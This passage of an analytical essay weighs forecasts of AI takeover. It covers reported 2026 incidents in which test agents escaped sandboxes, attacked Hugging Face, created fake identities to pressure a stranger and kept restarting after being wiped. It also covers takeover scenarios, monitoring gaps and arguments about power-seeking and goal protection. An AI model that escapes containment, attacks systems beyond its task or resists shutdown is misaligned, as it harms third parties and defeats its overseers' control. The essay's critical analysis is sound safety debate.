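The comparison with Szilard shows that someone can foresee a technology without being able to predict when it will arrive. This supports only half of their position, because Szilard was reasoning from a known physical process, and researchers have no comparably well-tested theory of what goals an AI system will acquire. A Lawfare reply to the book identifies three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first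 superhuman system.

The incidents of 2026 gave companies and governments an early warning they could act on. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) find the incidents less reassuring, stressing that swarms kept restarting after people wiped them out and that OpenAI was slow to disclose what had happened.

### Which premises rest on observation

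The first premise of Amodei's argument is the best supported, because METR's investigators could read the agents' reasoning, but most of that evidence comes from a single internal model. The claim that a later swarm would be similarly misaligned is a forecast. Companies now know about this failure and have good reason to train against it, although that training might also make models better at hiding the behaviour.

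Some direct evidence supports the second premise too. OpenAI and Anthropic have described AI speeding up their own research, and METR's November assessment of Anthropic supports the claim of faster progress. Amodei's dates also require this speedup to continue for months more, which nobody has observed yet.

The botnet is an extrapolation. In July the agents kept their hold on one company's servers for about two days, whereas the internet connects billions of devices. Faster progress in AI would help a swarm find and exploit weaknesses, but the swarm would also have to keep its hold on those devices while their owners and security companies worked to remove it. No agent in the 2026 incidents is known to have kept its hold despite a full shutdown. Security experts have also questioned whether any botnet could take over the entire internet.

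The argument also depends on the swarm having a reason to take control of the internet. Agents trying to beat a test had little use for millions of other people's computers. Some did collect access in case the group needed it, and a more capable group might collect much more, but predicting that it would go on to take control of the internet means guessing about its motives as well as its abilities.

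Cotra's "more than halfway" has a similar weakness. She compares two points six months apart on qualities such as ambition and deceptiveness, which nobody measures on a common scale. The earlier point also includes only cases that had become public, so part of the jump may reflect things companies had seen but not disclosed. Her six-month estimate depends on rapid capability growth, as Amodei's does, but it requires less growth because agents at OpenAI had already gained administrator control of a research cluster in July, and a small hidden deployment inside one company is a much nearer target than the whole internet.

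### From many computers to takeover

A botnet of the size Amodei describes could interrupt payments, communications and hospital services, and its controller could make demands by threatening further damage. This would be a disaster, but people could still disconnect machines, rebuild them from clean copies and fall back on manual work, at great cost. To take over, the controller would have to prevent this recovery for long enough to gain another source of power.

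*Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) argues that extinction scenarios are extrapolated from hacking a computer to controlling the physical world. Moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and Kaveh considers it impossible to prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without anyone noticing. This is a good objection to the idea that an AI in control of the internet would quickly control everything else.

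This argument is weaker against Cotra's scenario, in which people keep running the factories, power stations and armies while relying more and more on compromised AI, so the swarm would not first have to build its own industrial base. The least explained part of her scenario is the last step, where the swarm would need some way to make soldiers or weapons systems act on its behalf. Officials who rely on a model for advice or planning may be easy to mislead, but they can still refuse an order.

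### Whether the companies profit from alarm

Many of the people giving these warnings work for companies that might benefit from them. The technology critic Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg quotes, calls apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products seem more powerful and plays down their more ordinary harms. Others suspect the warnings are meant to hold back competitors. According to Berkowitz, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making the case to stop open-source AI and concentrate technological and economic power with Anthropic.

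In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf concludes that the industry cannot regulate itself. This is also a reason to give Amodei's word less weight when he is the main source for a claim, though it does not show that the claim is false.

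Defenders of the warnings reply that people with less to gain say much the same. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to speak out and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Axios, Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press than in private. If so, commercial pressure weakens the public warnings. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes Coxon accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", which either company would be unlikely to use as marketing. Employees have also petitioned for slower development. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the petition "very important".

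These views are not fully independent. People who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, and colleagues influence each other's estimates. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board, although he spoke as a private citizen. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, but Anthropic is a major customer for his data-centre capacity.

METR's unpaid investigators are further removed from the companies, although they depended on OpenAI for access. They confirmed that the agents had behaved about as badly as Amodei describes, but did not examine whether a future swarm could keep control of the internet. Someone who distrusts AI companies therefore has good reason to accept that the misaligned conduct was real, but the window of March to September 2027 rests mostly on Amodei's judgement.

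## The case that it is distant or may never come

The forecasts for 2027 depend on agents soon being able to do far more than they did in July 2026. Other researchers think the danger is decades or centuries away, and a few doubt it will ever arrive. Their view predates the systems now being debated, and its best-known early defenders built AI for a living.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In a February 2015 interview with Splinter, *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared working to stop AI turning evil with working on overpopulation on Mars. He said either might become a serious problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. Ng thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation programs had been trained on more English and Chinese than any person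 could read in a lifetime, but were still far worse than human translators. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng made the same comparison a year later, although he expected robots to take people's jobs.

Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had argued much the same a few months before Ng. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He argued that deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, could pick out pictures of cats without any grasp of what a cat is, and that it gave a machine no intentions or overall goals. He thought a successful malevolent AI would need both, along with a direct understanding of the world, a deep understanding of people, and hands or tools better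 than ours. He wrote that thirty years of work might, with spectacular luck, produce AI with "the intentionality of a lizard".

Brooks also cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, and forecasters strongly tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. He concluded that everyone was guessing. That is a fair criticism of confident short forecasts, but it applies equally to his own forecast of a few hundred years.

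The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wanted data. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, people with long records of work in the field. The question gave Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the answers of the 80 Fellows who replied (41%):

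| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years off as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that the survey had never asked about threats. Russell was worried even though he had answered "more than 25 years" himself. Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about the danger, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

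Dafoe and Russell were right about this, because a forecast of when a technology will arrive is not evidence of how dangerous it will be. The survey's categories are also very wide. Twenty-five years from March 2016 is 2041, so a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045, which is within the twenty-year horizon, gave the same answer as one who expected it in 3000. Only one of the four answers can be checked so far. No Fellow expected superintelligence within ten years, and it had not arrived by March 2026.

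### Whether agents can "go rogue"

Since the summer of 2026, sceptics have had real misbehaviour to explain. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described OpenAI's agents as a series of "civilizations" whose members grew giddy with excitement, desperately wanted things and died. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, called this description dangerously misleading. Marcus (2026) reprinted Seth's post with approval in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth thinks agents do not want or think anything, but follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". He worries that humanlike language distracts people from the poor sandboxing, makes them misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

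Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, made a similar argument about the cause of the incident. "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do," he said, adding that they communicated because training had rewarded them for it (Associated Press story carried by KSEV Radio, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, 2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun said that the agents did what people had asked and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

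Much of this fits the evidence, since OpenAI had trained its research model to persist and to work with other agents. But nobody asked the agents to break into Hugging Face, so LeCun's description is wrong if he meant it literally. Misra's explanation is easier to defend, since training can reward behaviour that developers never wanted. However, this is one of the main ways misalignment arises, so his explanation doesn't show that the agents were aligned.

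An AI does not need humanlike motives to cause harm, just as water needs none to flood a town. Dafoe and Russell made this point in 2016, when they located the danger in "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", which need not be malevolent or conscious. The word "rogue" can also describe an AI's conduct rather than its motives. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, uses it for an AI that acts beyond the task it was given.

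Some people, including Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, accept Seth's view of what AI is and still expect trouble controlling it. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) describes AIs as "internally hollow", with no underlying motivations, but calls controlling something more capable than all of humanity an immense challenge. Seth also wrote that the agents did "unexpectedly bad things". Seth's post is an argument about language and contains no forecast, so it gives little support to the view that the danger is far away.

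In *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2026) agrees that agents break into things because that is how they found to reach a goal somebody gave them. She thinks such agents could take down the internet, and modern life with it. But she doubts they would cause extinction, because the usual stories require agents to behave perfectly until people have handed over the money, the power grid and the weapons. Real agents hack things and make mistakes in full view. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth path to takeover, as long as visible failures make people more careful. Competition between companies pushes them to be less careful.

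Goedecke (2026) also defends the language Seth dislikes on practical grounds. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, he argues that treating agents as humanlike predicts their behaviour better than treating them as ordinary programs. People say that Amazon "wants" something without believing that a company has feelings, and the same shorthand would have led them to expect agents that divide up work, argue and make sacrifices for a group. But Goedecke is mostly fitting the idea to events that had already happened, and knowing how OpenAI trained the model would also have led people to expect cooperation. For judging the risk, it matters more whether either approach helps people predict what the next model will do when it gets stuck.

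### What today's systems may lack

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI. He spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist before leaving to found AMI Labs. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he expects large language models, the technology behind today's agents, to remain useful but never to reach real intelligence. His alternative is a "world model", which learns how its actions will change its physical surroundings.

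LeCun's main evidence is that AI handles symbols better than physical objects. He told an audience in Seoul in October that AI systems can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but robots struggle with household chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (金融界, 2026) also reports him saying that better system design and safety engineering can control the risks exposed by the recent incidents. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he dismissed AI conquest as science fiction at the same event, arguing that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule over people. He also said that today's AI mostly replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software development.

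That exception matters a lot here because breaking into computers is a software task. A system that cannot load a dishwasher may still be able to take over servers and accounts. LeCun's argument therefore gives little reason to think networks are safe. It is a much stronger argument against a quick takeover, since a system that cannot handle the physical world would still depend on people to repair power lines, make chips and keep data centres running.

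Sceptics have a mixed record at naming what AI lacks. In 2016 Etzioni told Inverse about a $50,000 contest to build a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test. About 8,000 teams competed and none scored above 60%, even on the multiple-choice part. Three years later his own institute's program scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams. Machine translation has since closed most of the gap Ng described. His remark that people learn differently still holds up, because language models train on far more text than any person reads.

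Brooks's claim about goals has held up less well. In July 2026, agents built with deep learning pursued an objective for days, making plans and changing them when something failed. Philosophers can argue over whether that counts as intent, but it hardly matters to the owner of a server. The argument that such systems cannot keep up a harmful course of action by themselves is no longer tenable. Ng's point that nobody could usefully work on the problem yet is also out of date, since researchers now have real cases to study.

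Brooks has done better on robots. In 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he reviews publicly every year. In the 2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he notes that nobody has solidly demonstrated a robot that can help an elderly person with even one task such as getting out of bed, and that the driverless taxi company Waymo still relies on people to step in remotely. His list puts an AI with the continuous existence of a mouse no earlier than 2030, a robot as attentive as a dog no earlier than 2048, and one that understands its own existence after 2050.

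Those last two dates fall beyond the twenty-year horizon, but the agents in July did damage without passing any of the three tests. They lacked the kind of lasting memory Brooks has in mind, but their message boards let the activity continue after individual agents stopped.

LeCun has a commercial stake in his argument, just as Amodei has in his. AMI Labs reportedly raised $1 billion to build what LeCun says is missing. If the company succeeds, his main reason for thinking AI cannot take over will weaken, and his case will rest on his confidence in safety engineering.

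Few of these arguments support the claim that the danger will never come. Ng and Brooks spoke of centuries, LeCun expects world models to be the next breakthrough, and only a quarter of Etzioni's respondents ruled out superintelligence altogether. Franzen (2026) argues in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, a reason that would hold at any date. This assumes that intelligence brings good values, which many philosophers reject. Franzen also expects people to have equally powerful AI on their side, but that helps only if those systems are under control.

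### Whether self-improvement slows down

LeCun's confidence in gradual progress would be misplaced if AI became good enough to speed up its own development, an argument that goes back to I. J. Good. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), one of the most detailed replies, gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

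Thorstad first argues that long-lasting accelerating growth is an extraordinary prediction, so people should think it unlikely until they have very good evidence. Defenders of the prediction answer that the world economy has sped up over thousands of years, which would make another acceleration less strange. Thorstad is right that predicting a long boom requires more evidence than predicting a short one, and a few fast months in 2026 are not evidence of decades of explosive growth.

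He then argues that good ideas get harder to find. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper illustrates this with Moore's law, the rough rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Economists have estimated that keeping this pace eventually took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The pace still continued for decades because the number of researchers grew. AI could supply research labour far faster than universities can, so the outcome depends on whether that labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

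Thorstad's next reason is that bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up its own development. If AI made half of the work of building a new model instantaneous, but the other half consisted of experiments and training runs that took as long as before, the whole process would be only twice as fast. AI might find ways to learn from fewer or smaller experiments, but until it does, the slow steps limit overall speed. This seems to be the best of the five arguments against forecasts of a sudden jump, because a laboratory with unlimited AI programmers could still have to wait for chips.

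The fourth argument is about physical limits. Chips, energy and money cannot grow without end, so AI capabilities must stop growing at some point, but that point need not be near human ability.

Last, Thorstad argues that each increase in computing power adds less intelligence than the last. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing have produced roughly steady gains in performance. Whether those gains are small depends on how performance is measured. On the usual chess rating, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by about ten, so a steady rise in rating greatly increases the ability to win. Chess programs surpassed every human player despite these diminishing returns.

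Thorstad also criticises the arguments for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that if each AI can build a slightly better one, enough generations will lead to superintelligence. Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) points out that this relies on a "proportionality thesis", the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system. If each gain helps less than the one before, the process could level off.

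In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh imagines a system that levels off because each improvement is half the size of the last. If it starts at 1 and gains ½, then ¼, then ⅛, it can improve forever without getting past 2.

Diminishing returns do not always have this result, though. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that ability becomes infinite within a finite time if and only if the lengths of the rounds of improvement add up to a finite total while the gains from them add up to infinity. Walsh's system does not meet this condition because its gains add up to only 1. But if the gains shrink more slowly, as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total has no limit. If the rounds also shorten quickly enough, for example with the nth taking 1/n^1.01 as long as the first, the result is a singularity even though every round adds less than the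 one before.

"Quickly enough" can still mean a long wait. If the first round in that example took a year, the singularity would come after about 100 years. If every round took at least a month, because training cannot go faster, ability would never become infinite in a finite time, however large the gains were.

An AI could cause a disaster without being infinitely intelligent, which no real machine will be. A system that levelled off at twice the ability of today's best models might be very dangerous on a network. Thorstad's arguments therefore most weaken forecasts that need superintelligence soon, such as Christiano's one in three chance within a year. They weaken Cotra's worry about a hidden rogue deployment much less, because it depends on far less growth.

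Thorstad's paper appeared in 2024, before there was much evidence of AI speeding up AI research. METR's November assessment of Anthropic provides some. This evidence counts against the idea that the difficulty of finding improvements had already cancelled out the extra research labour. But Thorstad's prediction concerns what happens after the easier improvements run out, and the speed-up is too recent to test that.

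## The case that this is an ordinary security problem

Some people who doubt that AI will take over still think the incidents of 2026 were serious. They think powerful software and careless companies already pose a danger, but one that people can manage much as they have managed the dangers of earlier technologies. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, have developed this position in the most detail.

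### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They do not predict that AI's effects will be small, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they later added that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

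In their argument about speed, Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages. Invention produces new AI methods, innovation turns the methods into products, and adoption is when people and organisations decide to use them. Narayanan uses programming as an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the argument. Language models came first, then code editors built on them, and then individuals used those editors to make simple apps. Each stage has its own speed limits, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

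They also describe control as something people build and maintain. They imagine a future in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025, but people and organisations still hold most of the control, and controlling AI makes up a growing share of ordinary work. They reject "fast takeoff", a sudden jump in what AI can do, and think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They call this their median outcome, which leaves room for worse ones, and give no probabilities.

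Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, that slow adoption does little to hold back attackers. A company may need years to reorganise its work around AI, which an attacker doesn't have to do. They thought the important question for attacks was whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, known as the offence-defence balance. They wanted governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They thought restricting which models companies can release would gain a few months at most before similar models became widely available.

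Narayanan and Kapoor were fairly calm about cyberattacks at that point. Automated tools had been finding software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Defenders had come to rely on the same tools, and they had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. But the two did not expect a smooth transition, and they warned that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies were poorly defended.

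### What the summer changed

The May essay was mostly about people misusing AI. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They were looking for a middle ground between security practitioners, who mostly saw companies failing to take basic precautions, and AI safety researchers, who mostly saw a crisis for alignment.

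They side with the practitioners and call the incidents "primarily a security story". They say known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they don't think old security methods will be enough as agents improve, and they are only cautiously optimistic that better ones can keep up. They think extra investment would do more good in technical restraints on agents than in alignment.

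Kapoor and Narayanan also disagree with many safety researchers about whether a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They say people assume it is because they imagine an endless list of things such an agent might do. They would rather identify specific risks and defend against each one. They consider cyberattack urgent because agents can carry it out alone. Their May essay suggests that other risks may differ because someone making a biological weapon must still get materials, use specialised equipment and have practical know-how, whereas a cyberattack can take place entirely on computers. They want investment in defences against biological and military risks too.

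This approach is only as good as its list of risks, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that theirs had a gap because in 2025 they paid too little attention to what could go wrong while companies were still developing and testing a model. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They underplayed how uneven AI progress can be, so they underestimated how quickly it could advance in cybersecurity.

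The first of these mistakes shows a limit of the 2025 argument, because slow adoption cannot delay the harm done by a model that is still in testing and has no customers. The second matters more for their current position, because restraints on agents work only if companies use them. Their answer is to make companies liable for what their agents do and to set standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

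Kapoor and Narayanan now think that agents might soon make cyberattacks widespread and that the evidence justifies urgent action. This puts them closer to Amodei than the word "normal" suggests. Their position is compatible with the part of Amodei's warning that has a date attached, which is a recoverable cyber disaster. They and Amodei disagree more about whether the damage would then keep growing. Kapoor and Narayanan think the summer's events support their view that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while agents are still far from causing serious harm.

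### The charge of negligence

Many security practitioners are blunter about the blame. Horatau (2026), a security engineer, calls the incident "a major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result" in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. Horatau points out that the field has struggled with sandboxes for more than 30 years. Engineers who build modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that something will eventually get out, so they add more barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. Horatau argues that OpenAI did not plan for an escape, even though it was testing a model trained to find and exploit weaknesses.

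Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, used to audit high-risk systems like those in nuclear power plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet. She said that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that OpenAI's was not truly sealed off (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Dan Guido, founder of the security company Trail of Bits, also saw a failure of containment, made worse because OpenAI had switched safeguards off (Сизов, 2026, *Помилка OpenAI призвела до злому Hugging Face на базі штучного інтелекту*). *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) extends the criticism to Anthropic and argues that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented both companies' testing failures.

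There is also evidence that OpenAI knew about some of its weaknesses. An anonymous employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors agents on its internal coding platform, but tests models on a separate system without monitoring by default. If so, OpenAI watched agents doing routine work more closely than agents it had asked to break into software. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives about poor monitoring during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so the models could come out on time.

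Poor isolation explains some of the incidents better than others. It works well for Anthropic, whose models were online because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. It works less well for the UK test, where the AI Security Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. No barrier failed there, but agents still created fake identities to pressure a stranger. Poor isolation can explain how an agent reached someone else's computer, but not why it attacked, since most software that ends up online by accident doesn't attack anything.

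Nuclear plants are also an imperfect model for AI companies. A company can cut a test off from the internet, but customers want agents that can use their email, edit their code and buy things online. Better isolation would make testing safer and could have prevented the July attack, but would do much less to control agents after release.

### Accidents in complex systems

A milder version of the security argument treats such failures as a predictable result of complicated technology. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote about "normal accidents" in 1984, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow thought some systems were bound to have accidents, even under flawless management, because their parts interact in unexpected ways and are so tightly linked that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) applied this and other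 theories from the study of organisations to AI, and recommended looking at the properties of the whole system around an accident instead of searching for one root cause.

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, applies the idea of a normal accident to the Hugging Face attack and compares the attack with the Morris worm. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He wanted to measure the size of the network, but the program spread far faster than he intended. Within hours it had reached about 6,000 machines, roughly 10% of the internet at the time, and many of them had stopped working.

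The administrators and researchers who stopped the worm were mostly strangers to one another and had to improvise. Their success persuaded officials that somebody should be in charge next time, which led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, at Carnegie Mellon University, which began with four part-time workers. Building similar teams elsewhere, and enough trust for them to work together, took until about 2005. The FAI commentary argues that society should use accidents that do little damage to prepare, but warns that society does not have nearly two decades to do so this time.

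The July attack is a poor example of a normal accident, though the comparison with the worm is useful. Perrow's theory concerns accidents that good management could not have prevented, whereas the security practitioners think good management would have prevented this one, and the record mostly supports them. OpenAI's staff had weeks to intervene, and on 27 June they looked at an alert and let the run continue. The impossible spreadsheet task in May fits Perrow's theory better, because nobody expected a missing file to lead to a message board used by many agents.

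Perrow thought society might need to redesign or abandon technologies that were prone to "normal accidents". The FAI commentary replies that people may decide to live with the accidents if a redesign would cost more. That was reasonable after the Morris worm, since people could clean the infected machines and start again, but it would be a bad choice for any accident that people could not recover from.

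### Who is responsible for an agent's actions

A company looks less responsible for an attack when people blame it on "rogue agents". In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) worry that this language will mislead the Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the several state attorneys general investigating OpenAI. They argue that investigators who start by asking why the model behaved as it did may end up building the company's defence for it. They want investigators to start with the people who set the goals, loosened the rules and decided to keep going.

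Nguyen and colleagues describe a 64-day sequence of operational failures, from 26 May to 29 July. They make the decision of 27 June look somewhat worse than it was by linking that day's alert to a message board with 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages. Those figures come from METR and describe activity that began on 8 July. The rest of the sequence still supports their case, especially OpenAI's decision to restart the tests on 7 July.

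Mathias Biilmann, whose company Netlify hosts websites, similarly complains in *Natural pacing through human accountability* (2026) that people in the wider debate readily credit humans with work on safety but rarely mention them when describing bad outcomes. If Netlify's employees attacked a competitor, even by accident, Biilmann would expect serious legal consequences and could hardly blame the company's cloud platform. He thinks holding companies to that standard would slow AI development to a natural pace. But he considers it naive to ignore AI researchers' fears.

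*AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes AI agents as a new form of delegation. Powerful people have often set a goal and been surprised by what others did to achieve it. With AI, the results come faster and fewer people have to agree first. Involving fewer people removes a safeguard, because an employee who thinks an order is illegal can refuse it or tell someone.

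*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer 2026, written with Nobel Suhendra) makes a philosophical version of the argument. It describes language models as "plot extenders" that carry on with whatever is already under way. In this view, they cannot step back and assess whether a plan still makes sense, so they cannot take responsibility for it. Some agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, which is hard to reconcile with this view. Even if Archer and Suhendra are right, an agent that cannot question a bad plan is not safe to connect to a network.

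Booth reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI companies to disclose a safety incident only if it could kill or badly injure over 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the July attack. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said on X that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure. Thallam suggests that Congress could set up a system for reporting incidents.

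The case for corporate responsibility is convincing, but holding OpenAI liable for everything its agents did would not show how dangerous future agents will be or whether they will be harder to contain. Nguyen and colleagues go further and write that no evidence suggests these agents could not be controlled. OpenAI did eventually shut them down, but its first clean-up failed within days. Liability is also limited in practice, because no company could pay for damage on the scale Amodei describes.

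### Whether defenders can stay ahead

Alignment researchers, including Stephen Casper, reply that security protects people only while defenders can match the agents. If agents keep improving, a barrier that works this year may fail next year, leaving an agent with harmful aims free to pursue them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, asked Booth what to expect from "much more powerful models" if people cannot contain this one. Peter Wildeford supports stronger containment but told Booth that people should also prepare for a world where best practices aren't good enough. The anonymous OpenAI employee said the company always tries to fix the holes its models find, but cannot fix everything "that a creative AI can do".

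AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, had already disputed the idea that control is enough without alignment. It also objected to setting risks aside because they seem speculative or distant. The reply gained some force in 2026, when attacks by agents under test became a real risk.

AI agents could overwhelm a defence without beating human experts at everything. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) argues that an agent is useful to an attacker if it excels in just one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. Defenders can use AI too, and nobody yet knows which side will gain more. Most companies will face attackers whose models are no better than the ones available for defence. An AI company testing its newest model is in a harder position, because that model may be more capable than any other the company can use to guard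 it.

The strongest objection to treating the problem as ordinary security is that, in most security work, the defenders do not also build the attacker and make it more capable every few months. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this objection, since they say restraints will work only with enough investment. They don't say how anyone would know that the investment had fallen short before something went badly wrong.

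The other complaint from Casper's side is that a theory that fits every incident explains little. The journalist Derek Thompson lists some of the things Narayanan and Kapoor consider normal for a new technology, including financial bubbles, powerful monopolies, lost jobs, an early period of "safety chaos" and an arms race between attackers and defenders. With a list that long, almost any bad news about AI could count as normal.

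The complaint is only partly fair. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had tried to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. They acknowledged that some of their expectations, including the one about basic precautions, were wrong. But they corrected the theory while keeping its main claims, and a critic can reasonably ask what would make them give those up. An agent that kept its hold on a well-defended network despite a serious effort to remove it would be very hard to describe as an ordinary security failure.

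## Whether AI systems would pursue goals against human wishes

Better barriers would have helped in July 2026, but agents that are always looking for a way out are much harder to contain. The first disagreement is about agents' goals. Amodei's botnet and Cotra's hidden swarm both involve agents that seek control and try to keep it. LeCun, by contrast, thinks the July agents did what people had asked, and Seth thinks agents do not want anything.

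### The argument and the objections to it

The argument that a capable AI system would seek power comes mainly from Omohundro and Bostrom. It has four steps, and critics have objected to each one.

1. Training can give an AI system goals that its developers did not intend. The agent that ignored the coin and went to its old spot had learned the wrong goal even though its rewards were correct, because both goals had earned the same reward during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers it fair to object that training a system for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. It might also do the task without wanting anything.
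2. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and more time in operation. This depends on the goal, though. If an AI's only aim is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, Gallow points out, hoarding resources would just delay the milk. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that this step also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.
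3. A capable agent will notice that resources and continued operation would help it. Few people dispute this for very advanced systems, but agents can misjudge their situation. The ones that attacked Hugging Face were worried about a check that OpenAI's scorer did not contain.
4. The agent will therefore tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Gallow objects that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. An agent would also have to consider what would happen if people caught it.

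Bostrom also expected AI systems to protect their goals from change, since an agent with new goals is less likely to achieve the old ones. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality (choosing suitable means to one's ends) does not require an agent to protect its goals. Even if they are right, a trained system might do so anyway.

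None of these objections shows that power-seeking is impossible. But each step in the argument describes a tendency, so the doubts accumulate, and someone who finds every step fairly likely can still think the conclusion unlikely.

### One outcome or three

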